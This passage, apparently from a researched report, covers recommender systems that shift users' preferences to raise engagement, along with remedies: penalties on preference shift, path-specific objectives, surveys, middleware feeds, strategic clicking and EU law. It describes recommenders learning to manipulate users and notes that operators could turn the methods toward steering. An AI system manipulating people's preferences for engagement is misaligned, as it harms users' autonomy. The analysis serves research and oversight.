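Suppose that steering a user towards a new interest gains 0.2 expected clicks and moves her 0.4 from the baseline. Steering then changes *J* by 0.2 − 0.4λ. With λ = 0.3, steering raises *J* by 0.08, and once λ exceeds 0.5, it lowers *J*. But this threshold depends on the baseline. If the user would have moved 0.3 in the same direction anyway, and the operator measures from there, steering moves her only 0.1, and λ has to exceed 2 before steering lowers *J*.

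Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out how an operator could estimate *D* before deploying a recommender:

1. Train a model on logs of what users saw and what they chose. The model infers their changing preferences from these choices, using an assumed rule that links the two.
2. Use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would change under the new recommender.
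3. Compare the result with "safe" shifts. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random, which the researchers call the natural shift.
4. Train the recommender on simulated users, with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts.

The distance is how much more the user values the items she picks than she would have with the baseline preferences. If she values them at 8 points but would have valued them at 3 without the shift, the distance is 5.

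In their experiment, the penalised system gave equal weight to the value of the chosen items under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as setting λ to one third for each of the two baselines. The table gives the average total value over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
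|---|---|---|---|
| Next click, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-run system got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences until they chose items their earlier selves would have found worthless. The short-sighted system shifted them in the same direction, but less far. Adding the penalty to the long-run system raised the sum of the three scores from about 6.3 to about 16. Because the training maximised that sum, the increase is good evidence that the training worked, but not that users were better off.

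The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of the plain next-click system, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

These figures come from a version in which the researchers could read the simulated users' true preferences. A real operator would have to rely on the learned model. When both training and evaluation used that model, it overestimated the unpenalised system's score under natural preferences, giving 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. It still correctly ranked the penalised system higher. An operator that used the model to compare the two systems would therefore have made the right choice, but one that checked only the unpenalised system against a fixed limit might have wrongly approved it.

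The simulated users had only one dimension of preference, and the researchers deliberately built a setting in which a system optimizing for the long run would benefit from changing users' preferences. The method also needs logs from a varied set of past recommenders, because a model trained on only one kind of feed has little basis for predicting the effects of another.

A random feed is an odd standard of naturalness, too. As with a chronological baseline, a party could shift it by posting more.

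### Rewarding the clicks of an unchanged user

The operator can change which clicks count instead of adding a penalty. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a recommender as a diagram of causes and effects. One arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's opinions, and another from her opinions to her clicks, which are the reward. The paper proves that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

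Removing either the effect of posts on the user's opinions or the effect of changed opinions on the reward removes the recommender's incentive to change those opinions. The operator can't remove the first effect, but it can remove the second by training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks.

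A comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, gives an example in which a recommender suggests five posts in a row and the user leaves as soon as she declines one. She accepts each cat post with probability 0.5. She accepts the first panda post with probability 0.4, but it makes her so fond of pandas that she is certain to accept the other four. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so a system that counts actual clicks shows pandas. A system that counts the clicks she would make with her original preferences uses a probability of 0.4 for every panda post. That gives an average of about 0.66 clicks, so the system shows cats.

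Whether the method removes the incentive depends on how the operator obtains the click model. A model trained on ordinary logs learns from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, and those changes become part of its predictions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) also says that the common practice of predicting clicks from past data can leave the incentive in place. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the site offered it on its own. However, a model that learns from one post per user has far less data, and its recommendations may be much worse.

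The comment with the panda example was a response to Armstrong and Gorman (2021), who argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that the method can fail even with a good model. They imagine a mobile game that chooses a new player's first opponent in order to sell her things. If it picks a strong opponent with a flashy, expensive sword, she correctly learns that swords are useful but wrongly concludes that the flashy one is best. The designers remove the false belief from the reward but leave the useful knowledge in. If the two tend to change together, a system that pursues the knowledge may also produce the false belief. Everitt's team replied that they agreed a system without the incentive can still influence people as a side effect.

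### Ignoring one route to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this idea to systems that make many decisions over time. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate action, and give political beliefs as a likely example. The system gets no credit for any reward that it obtains by changing a delicate part. It evaluates each action *a* by the expected value of

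*G*(*a*, *z̄*)

where *z̄* is the state the user's preferences would have reached under some default, whatever the system actually did.

In their illustration, a robot is on its way to an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot could push that person into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in. A robot with the path-specific objective calculates as though the person would still be on the path after a push, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

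A recommender that works this way won't cultivate a taste for thrillers, but it will recommend thrillers to users who develop that taste for other reasons. This avoids holding users to their old tastes. However, if the operator creates the taste by secretly boosting thrillers by hand, the ranker will go on to exploit it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty by giving good service. They tried three defaults: interests frozen at their starting point, interests under a random recommender, and interests that grow slightly towards each user's favourite topic. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, had little effect on accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

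None of them stopped the drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and even a random recommender changed their interests. The simulation also helps explain why moving learners between copies of the site failed earlier. Swapping slowed learning, which slowed the drift, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, and in this simulation that changes their interests faster, whatever the system's incentives.

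The method is therefore safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that only deliberate action is likely to harm them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are influenced from many directions. The experiment in which people switched on X's algorithm is some evidence against this, since their policy attitudes changed and there was no sign that anyone had intended it.

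The data requirements are also severe. The operator needs a causal diagram of its users, some way to observe their preferences, and a simulator. Experiments on users can't replace the simulator for effects that take more than one step. An operator can show someone a series of posts or withhold them, but it can't show her the posts and keep her preferences as they would have been without them.

### Welcome and unwelcome changes

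All of these methods treat a change in preferences as something to avoid or ignore. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that some users want their preferences to change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't enjoy a film or wishing one liked exercise.

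Suppose a user dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and a recipe site could bring this about, gaining 0.2 clicks and moving the user's preferences 0.4 from the baseline. Suppose the site could also make a dieter crave doughnuts, with the same gain in clicks and the same distance from the baseline. The penalised objective gives both changes the same score, so any λ that prevents the craving also prevents the liking for mushrooms. A better baseline does not help, because neither user would have changed without the site.

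The objection seems right, but acting on it would require an operator to learn people's meta-preferences, and behaviour is a poor guide to them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, observes that people may spend a lot of time on content that offers them little long-term value, which signals to the system that they want more of it.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for a user's consent before showing an item that would change her preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they are going to see. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for musicals from the 1970s, and let her correct them. The second idea is much more practical. To ask for consent, the system would have to predict how each item would affect each user, and a feed of 35 posts would require many questions.

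Asking users about their preferences can change their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a system could influence users' meta-preferences. It could first persuade a user that she ought to care more about politics, then make her care more with her full consent.

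Kanwal and Tran propose turning meta-preferences into constraints. A system could pursue a user's well-being only in ways that keep the conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values below a set limit, and that she does not reject when she looks back at the end. The second condition is weak by itself, because a user whom the system has thoroughly converted will approve of what it did. They therefore also propose a limit on manipulation, but they have not tested any of these constraints on a working system.

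Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper formalizes the same difficulty. It compares eight objectives that differ in which version of the user judges the outcome. A system judged by the final version may manipulate the user as long as she ends up content, while one judged by the initial version may hold her to wishes she has outgrown. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that optimizes for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

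The most cautious of the eight objectives requires every possible version of the user to be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. Bob's two versions disagree about conspiracy posts, so under this objective the system can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues found that each objective either permitted unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

### Asking users about posts

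Large platforms survey a small sample of users about particular posts, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and use the predictions in ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends this approach where better evidence is missing. The institute defines long-term value by users' deliberate, forward-looking aspirations. It considers the settings users choose to be the most reliable evidence of those aspirations, although only a fraction of users touch their settings.

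Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. Social Media Today reports that Meta put the match between its earlier recommendations and users' true interests at only 48.3%. Meta says the new model recommends more niche, high-quality videos and has increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

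At TikTok, Deng and Xiong (2024) used surveys to find videos that upset people, because ordinary signals of displeasure are scarce and ranking models tend to neglect them.

These surveys correct the error of treating everything people watch as something they want, but they do much less about preference change. A man who has spent six months watching more and more conspiracy videos can truthfully answer that the next one matches his interests perfectly. To learn whether he is glad to have developed those interests, Facebook would have to ask him that separately.

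The choice of survey question can also bring back the incentive that a short horizon removes. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) presents a survey measure and links it to whether users come back. It reports that adding the measure to the last stage of ranking on a social platform increased engagement and retention while reducing exposure to low-quality content. Users may well benefit, but an operator that chooses survey questions because the answers predict return visits is again selecting for long-run engagement, and habit-forming posts could score well.

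### Facebook's test of preference amplification

Facebook has also tested a limit aimed at the feedback between recommendations and tastes. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) models users who drift slightly towards recommendations that suit them and away from those that don't. In the model this process never settles, and even a mild initial liking for one category leads to more and more recommendations from it. The effect is stronger when the system shows the top-scoring items with less randomness.

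In simulations, users who initially had some liking for problematic content became more likely to get it over time, even when it was rare on the platform. Bhagat and colleagues therefore considered both removing problematic items for everyone and intervening only for those users.

In a test on a large video recommender, the targeted remedy demoted videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed, for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Exposure to them fell, and overall engagement rose by 2%.

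The rise suggests that the ranking had been showing these users more of these videos than was good even for engagement. But it isn't clear from the published account whether they lost interest in the videos or just saw fewer of them.

The account also does not mention asking the affected users, many of whom might have agreed. Facebook decided which taste not to amplify and demoted items for selected people. An operator could use the same method to demote coverage of a strike at one of its warehouses for people who had been reading a lot about it.

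### An operator that does not want limits

The main limitation of all these methods is that they work only if the operator wants to be restrained. The operator chooses λ, the baseline, the list of delicate preferences and the survey question, and it can change any of them later. Suppose it values the user's new opinion as much as one extra click. Steering in the worked example is then worth 1.2 instead of 0.2, and λ would have to exceed 3 to prevent it, but the same operator sets λ. The operator can edit limits written into a language model's prompt just as easily.

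Some of the methods could also serve a manipulator. If the operator replaces the baseline with the opinion it wants users to hold, the formula *J* = *G* − λ*D* penalises the system whenever a user is far from that opinion, so training will favour recommendations that bring the user closer to it. The model that Carroll and colleagues built to predict harmful shifts before deployment would also help an operator find the most persuasive recommender without testing it on anyone.

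Limits on training don't touch manual steering either, since an operator can still boost any post after the ranker has scored it.

Commercial interest will support some limits. Facebook's demotion and Meta's surveys both raised engagement, so the company had a reason to keep them. The preference penalty reduced engagement by 30% in simulation, and the papers that introduced it and path-specific objectives do not report that any platform has used either method.

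A limit can bind an unwilling operator only if someone else sets it and can check it. The training objective is hard to check. The cryptographic proofs described earlier could show that a particular model produced a feed, but not what the operator had trained it to do. Results would be easier to check. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that outsiders survey users about whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control. Outsiders could do this without the operator's help. Such surveys would detect an addictive feed but miss one that had changed what users want, because those users would not regret their time on the platform.

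An outside body could also require a large platform to keep a random group of users on an agreed baseline feed. Periodically, this group and users of the normal feed would choose freely from the same set of posts. Comparing their choices would give an estimate of the average *D* that doesn't rely on the operator's model of its users. The comparison would still miss anything the operator did to both groups, such as removing a subject from the platform.

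## Giving users or third parties control of the ranking

An operator can remove any limit it sets for itself. Another kind of safeguard moves some ranking decisions from the operator to users, or to third parties that users choose. Researchers use the term "middleware" for third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content on a user's behalf. How much this safeguard protects users depends on which parts of the recommendation pipeline the operator no longer controls.

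| Arrangement | Who picks the candidate set | Who decides the order | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls inside the platform | The operator | The operator, following the user's settings | The defaults, the data and the meaning of each setting |
| Browser add-on | Mostly the operator | The add-on | The phone app and the ability to block the add-on |
| Open network with custom feeds | Whoever runs the feed | Whoever runs the feed | The main app, its default feed and most data on clicks |

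### Settings and written requests

Many platforms have buttons such as "not interested" and "show more". According to Barua, Wang and Zhang (*Compass*, 2026), people seldom use them, partly because the effects are hard to see. The buttons also don't record a reason. Someone who clicks "not interested" on a video of a politician shouting may be tired of the politician, the shouting or politics in general, and the operator decides which of these to act on.

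People can explain their reasons in a written request, but they find it hard to describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed, which software then built from posts on the social network Bluesky (*Social Media Feed Elicitation*). A language model interviewed some of them about what the feed was for and which posts it should leave out. The others revised their descriptions alone, with similar instructions. In the interview group, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% preferred the one built from their first description. Those who worked alone were split almost evenly between the two feeds.

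Whoever runs the interview also chooses the questions. An operator could ask whether a user wants fewer gloomy stories about business but never ask about sponsored posts, and her answers would still look like her own wishes.

The operator also interprets the user's request. If a user asks for less politics, the operator could count posts about a strike at its own warehouse as political, but not its own statement opposing a new tax. The user would see fewer political posts, as she asked, and might never notice which ones were missing.

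In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a system in which a language model turns a user's request into rules that the user can review and edit. A fixed formula then ranks the posts, and users can see which rules affected a post. Ten people tried three versions of the system, and seven found that it had misread why they reacted to a post. Participants' trust depended more on seeing results and correcting mistakes than on how much the controls let them express. Ten people are too few to generalise from, but visible rules let users check how the system interpreted their requests. The operator of a commercial platform could still display one rule and run another, and users would need an audit to find out.

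### Reordering a feed by chosen values

A browser add-on takes the ordering away from the operator. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested one way of doing this with posts from people's own X feeds. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and power. The user gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's ranking score was

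*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is the post's score on value *i* and *w*ᵢ is the user's weight. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5. A post about a neighbour's charity run scores 4 on caring and 0 on power, for a total of 4. A post praising a domineering boss who looks after his staff scores 5 on caring and 6 on power, for a total of 5 − 3 = 2, so it ranks lower.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves using sliders. Those who changed one slider identified their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several.

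If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise their feed, an accuracy of 72.6% means they recognised it in about 45% of trials, and 61.5% means about 23%. Unlike ordinary users, they were offered a small bonus for getting every answer right and could see both versions side by side. An operator that offered such sliders but quietly ignored them would probably get few complaints.

The sliders changed the feeds a great deal. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19, the new order had almost no correlation with X's (a mean of 0.06, where 1 means the same order). Their settings also tended to agree with the values they had reported in a questionnaire. Such an add-on can therefore replace the operator's ordering, even if users have trouble confirming the change.

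### What an add-on can't reach

In these experiments, the software chose from roughly 210 to 270 posts that X had already selected. If a user wanted posts about achievement and X had sent none, the sliders could not add any. Suppose a selection of 200 posts would normally include ten about a strike, but the operator removes nine of them. An add-on can move the remaining post to the top of the feed, but it cannot show the other nine because it never receives them.

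Compass, an add-on for YouTube Shorts built by Barua and colleagues, partly gets around this limit. It inserts and removes videos, and it also imitates a user's viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own ranker learns the user's stated preferences. It prompts users to reconsider those preferences as they browse. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3% of feeds with Compass and 20.3% of feeds in a comparison group, whose members had to set their preferences and start the adjustment themselves.

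The comparison group refined its preferences an average of 0.14 times per person, or one change among seven people, while the Compass group averaged 11.5. Even volunteers in a study of feed controls hardly used them without a reminder, so most ordinary users will probably stay on the default setting. Most participants in the X experiment described earlier were on the default feed when the experiment began. A legal duty to offer an alternative feed helps only those who switch to it, and switching does not remove the accounts that the algorithm led them to follow.

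Reminders solve part of the problem, but they give the maker of the add-on some influence over what people decide to want. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on tools for better decisions, also warns that platforms might resist add-ons because showing people less engaging content would cost them advertising revenue. A platform could redesign its pages to stop the add-on from working, or discard imitated viewing as fraud.

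### Feeds that anyone can run

Bluesky, which has over 45 million users, has let anyone build a feed since 2023. Its posts are public and it uses an open protocol, so a feed-builder's software can search the whole network, pick posts and send the app an ordered list. The feed-builder controls which posts are considered as well as their order.

*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 feed-builders and two developers of feed-building tools, and on an analysis of 88,302 feeds. Nearly all the builders were unpaid hobbyists, and 21 of the 24 used somebody else's tool. Most matched posts by keyword. Some wanted mainly to deliver useful posts, while others ran their feeds as communities, welcoming newcomers and settling disputes.

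Most of the feeds have tiny audiences. Bluesky does not reveal who views a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted likes. About 44% of feeds had none. Among the rest, the median was three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The feeds had 1.3 million likes in total, and the researchers found more than 33 million accounts on the network, so at most 4% of accounts had liked any custom feed. Likes understate use, since people can read a feed without liking it, and one builder described serving a million people at once during major events. Still, the figures are not evidence that most users have looked for a new ranker.

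Bluesky has kept some of an operator's advantages. It decides how prominently the app displays custom feeds, and feed builders complained that new users often don't know these feeds exist. One said the app still suggested the same top feeds as two years earlier. Bluesky's own Discover feed can use data on clicks and views that most builders have never had, although the company has begun to share such data. As of 2024, Bluesky stored 98.9% of users' data on its own servers.

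### A feed-builder can become an operator

The builder of a popular feed has the same opportunities to manipulate users as a platform. One interviewee turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could buy a successful feed and use it to push an agenda without subscribers finding out. The interviews don't show how often such changes happen, but nothing in the system prevents them.

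Advertising income adds to the temptation for feed builders. The builder of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 from adverts over the past year. Adverts make up about 2% of the feed, and each carries a hashtag that readers can mute. The builder approves each advert and donates about half of the income. Readers rely on the builder's honesty, much as X's users rely on its owner's.

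The makers of feed-building tools have wider reach. One tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of Bluesky's custom feeds in 2024. Another, Bluesky Feed Creator, inserts an advert for itself after every 100 posts, and builders can't remove it. A toolmaker with a political aim could insert political content into thousands of feeds at once.

Publishing a feed's rules would let subscribers notice if its purpose changed. Some tools already publish them, but most feeds reveal nothing about their rules. Builders have a reason to keep them secret, because anyone who knows the exact keywords can put them in spam. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing subscribers examples of posts that the feed includes and excludes, which would reveal its purpose without giving spammers the exact rules.

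Open networks have two advantages over a closed platform. A user can drop a feed without losing her account or the people she follows. And because the posts are public, an auditor can collect them independently and look for what a feed has left out, which audits of X could not do. Such audits work best for feeds with simple rules. The most-liked custom feed on Bluesky, "For You", is now a personalised one, and an auditor would need the data the feed's software has about each reader to judge whether it had treated a post fairly.

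### Users who choose their clicks carefully

People can also resist without new tools by considering how their clicks will affect later recommendations. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and nearly 60% said they deliberately acted to shape their feeds. One watched even uninteresting videos to the end if they were on favoured subjects. Others avoided subjects they liked because they didn't want the app to show them more.

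The researchers also modelled this behaviour as a two-stage game in which the system first observes what a user consumes, then uses that to decide what to recommend. Suppose a viewer likes both popular comedy and Welsh folk music. She would enjoy three comedy videos today, but watching them would cut the chance that the system recognises her interest in folk music from 100% to 80%. If recognition would bring her 20 more enjoyable videos later, watching the comedy gains her three videos now but loses her an average of four later, so she skips it.

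In the model, people with minority tastes avoid mainstream items they would enjoy and may consume niche items they dislike. This gives the system an exaggerated picture of the group, which makes recommendations worse for its other members. Haupt and colleagues suggest that a platform could promise to ignore some clicks, as in a private browsing mode. About 30% of the people they surveyed said such a mode would change what they watched.

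These drawbacks arise even though the platform in the model has exactly the same goals as its users. Careful clicking protects users less when the operator is manipulative. Their clicks show the operator what they would like to see, but the operator can still promote something else. A promise to ignore some clicks also offers little protection unless someone can check that the operator keeps it.

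Users can also click less when their opinions start to move. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, modelled a user whose opinion after each click is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' opinions and the recommended post. If she doesn't click, the post drops out of the average. Whenever her opinion is further than a certain limit from where it began, she becomes less likely to click. They proved that her probability of clicking falls to zero if constant clicking would eventually push her past that limit.

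Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the original opinion, 0.3 for friends and 0.2 for the post. Everyone starts at 0, and the platform always recommends posts at 1. Friends who click on everything settle at 0.2/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.29. A user whose limit is 0.25 eventually stops clicking, and her opinion settles at (0.3/0.8) × 0.29, or about 0.11. She avoids more than 60% of the shift, but the rest still reaches her through her friends.

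The model's assumptions favour the user, because she always knows how far her opinion has moved and her original opinion keeps pulling her back. Covert influence is harder to track, and most participants in the experiment that reordered hostile posts on X did not notice the change. The defence also demands a lot of the user, who may have to give up the recommendations altogether to keep her opinions.

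### When users act together

A group can influence a recommender more than one careful user can. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) examines users who deliberately interact with niche items to improve recommendations for people with niche tastes. In a simulation with a very large group, these recommendations improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) considers a group that edits its playlists to make a music service recommend a particular song to everyone else. It measures the group's success by "amplification", which is the song's share of recommendations divided by its share of the training data. A value above 1 means that the group has disproportionate influence.

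Groups could use negative feedback in the same way. If a ranker learns from "not interested" clicks or reports, an organised campaign against a journalist could raise the predicted probability that people who have never complained about her posts will do so. With X's August weight of −234 for reports, raising the predicted probability of a report by a tenth of a percentage point would lower a post's score by 0.234. The predicted probability of a like would have to rise by about 47 percentage points to offset this. It is unknown how many coordinated reports it would take to change X's predictions that much.

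An operator therefore needs some way to discount organised abuse. But a filter that discards suspicious complaints also gives the operator a plausible excuse to discard genuine ones, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had discarded.

### What a company learns from other people

A more basic objection to relying on individual control is that a company doesn't need much data about a particular person to manipulate her, because it can use what it has learned from everyone else.

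Suppose Maya forbids an online shop to keep her history. The shop has learned from ten million other customers that people browsing on a phone after midnight seldom compare prices, so when Maya opens the app at one in the morning, it shows her the expensive headphones first. She could also try to withhold the time and her device type, but recommenders make worse suggestions when they have less data, as YouTube does in a private browsing window. Most people would probably rather hand over the data.

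Giving users more choice within the same system doesn't remove the problem either. If Maya asks for series like the two she has just enjoyed, the system needs other viewers' histories to determine which series are similar. The results narrow her options before she adjusts anything, and most people adjust very little.

One reply is that privacy still limits how precisely a company can target someone. Without Maya's history, the shop can exploit what late-night customers do on average, but not her own habit of spending after an argument. This does protect Maya, but the headphones stay at the top of the list.

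Choosing between rankers differs from adjusting one. If someone else orders Maya's feed, the first company can't use what it knows about other people to order it. Competition would also give operators a reason to treat users well. But people are poor judges of slow effects on their own opinions, so a harmful feed could still win customers. The new ranker may also learn from its other users, as the personalised feeds on Bluesky do.

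Even a good choice of feed mainly protects the person who makes it. In the imaginary election described earlier, the platform reached 3 million voters and had to switch about 0.67% of them to change the result. If a tenth of those voters moved to feeds the platform did not control, it would have to switch about 0.74% of the rest. Those who left would be safer from the platform's influence, but the election result would still affect them.

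## Law and institutional checks

Custom feeds and add-ons mostly protect the people who use them. A law can set rules for every feed, including the feeds of people who never open their settings, and punish operators that break those rules. But a regulator has to discover a breach before it can enforce the law. In the United States, the Constitution may protect an operator's choice of what to promote. A government with power over recommenders can also use that power to promote its own views.

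### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. It imposes stricter duties on larger services, as the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains. The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these platforms directly and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

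All platforms except those of small companies must describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and why they matter. A shop that ranks products mainly by commission would have to disclose this. But an operator with one hidden multiplier in its ranking formula could argue that it isn't a main parameter, and nobody reading the terms could tell that it exists.

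Platforms must also tell a user when they demote the user's post for being illegal or against their rules, and give a reason. In July 2024, a court in Amsterdam ruled that X had broken this duty when it restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher. Platforms do not have to give this notice when they boost a post. If an operator boosts one party's posts, the other parties' posts sink, but the operator does not have to explain this to them because it has not acted against their posts.

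Very large platforms must also offer a feed that is not based on profiling, meaning it doesn't use personal data to predict what the user will like. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, a critique from the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, Szymielewicz complains that these feeds are usually chronological or show whatever is trending, and that no very large platform makes them the default. Many people who try them switch back, which lets platforms claim that users prefer the engagement-based feed. In October 2025, another Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch Facebook and Instagram users keep such a feed once they had chosen it, instead of returning them to the default.

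This rule does not prevent an operator from boosting posts based only on what they say, because such a boost treats every user alike and needs no profile. An operator could multiply the scores of one party's posts by 1.3 in a list of trending posts, and the list would still count as a feed without profiling. A strictly chronological feed has no scores to multiply, though the operator could still remove posts from it.

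The most ambitious duty is risk management. At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect, a very large platform must assess how its service could harm elections, public debate, mental health and several other interests. The assessment must cover its recommender, and the platform must reduce the risks it finds, if necessary by changing the ranking. Independent auditors check its compliance. A regulator can therefore act against a badly run feed without proving that anyone meant to manipulate users, which is the hardest thing to establish through an outside audit.

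Finally, very large platforms must give eligible researchers already public data on request, and since October 2025 those approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study these risks. The Commission can demand that a platform explain how its recommender works. Szymielewicz writes that the arrangements for auditors and researchers are still at an early stage.

### The case against X

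The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, the first fine under the DSA. The fine was for breaches unrelated to ranking, including a paid blue checkmark that deceived users, an unreliable public archive of adverts, and too little data access for researchers (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

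The part of the case about X's recommender remains open. The European Commission extended it on 26 January 2026, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. The extension covers X's planned switch to a recommender based on Grok (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*). The Commission's public list of enforcement steps, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no preliminary finding or decision on X's recommender since the extension.

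The same announcement opened a separate investigation into the Grok chatbot, after users had it produce sexualised images of real people, including children. That case exposed a weakness in letting platforms assess themselves. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included it because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If platforms can choose which systems to assess, a platform that uses a language model to boost posts could leave that model out. Vergnolle adds that the Commission is under intense pressure from the American government to enforce the DSA less.

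The fine led to a plan that is useful to auditors, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. In it, X promised eligible researchers free access to public data and agreed to stop prohibiting them from scraping it from the site. X has six months to carry out the plan, and an external audit will follow. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit itself, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

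### The case against TikTok

The Commission has gone further with TikTok, announcing on 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, that the feed can trap people in "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to the engagement-based recommender of a major social network.

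Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. One official told reporters that the tests had not really needed the exact algorithm. That makes sense here, since an investigator can count how many similar videos a user receives without knowing why the system picked them. The algorithm would matter much more in a case about a secret boost.

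Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows how little TikTok revealed in its own report assessing the risk. TikTok has models that are supposed to break up runs of similar videos, but it did not disclose in the report how much repetition they allow. It rated the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. The models deal with videos that break no rules, so removal figures can't show whether a user still gets, for example, five videos in a row about extreme dieting.

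The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal. It says viewing time can currently outweigh a user's click on "not interested". TikTok called several of the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). TikTok can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

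This was the third preliminary finding against TikTok in 2026. One in February concerned addictive design, including its "highly personalised recommender system", and one in July concerned minors' accounts. A July finding against Instagram and Facebook also named their recommendation algorithms, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). None of these is a final decision. A separate case, opened after Romania's 2024 presidential election, concerns TikTok's handling of election risks, mainly those from outsiders who exploited the recommender. It has not produced a preliminary finding.

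The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. This would reduce the incentive to feed compulsive habits. But platforms would then have to rely more on something else, probably including their own judgement of what each video is about, so it would be more important for outsiders to be able to check those judgements.

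### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban binds companies of any size that supply or use such a system in the EU, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system falls under the main ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
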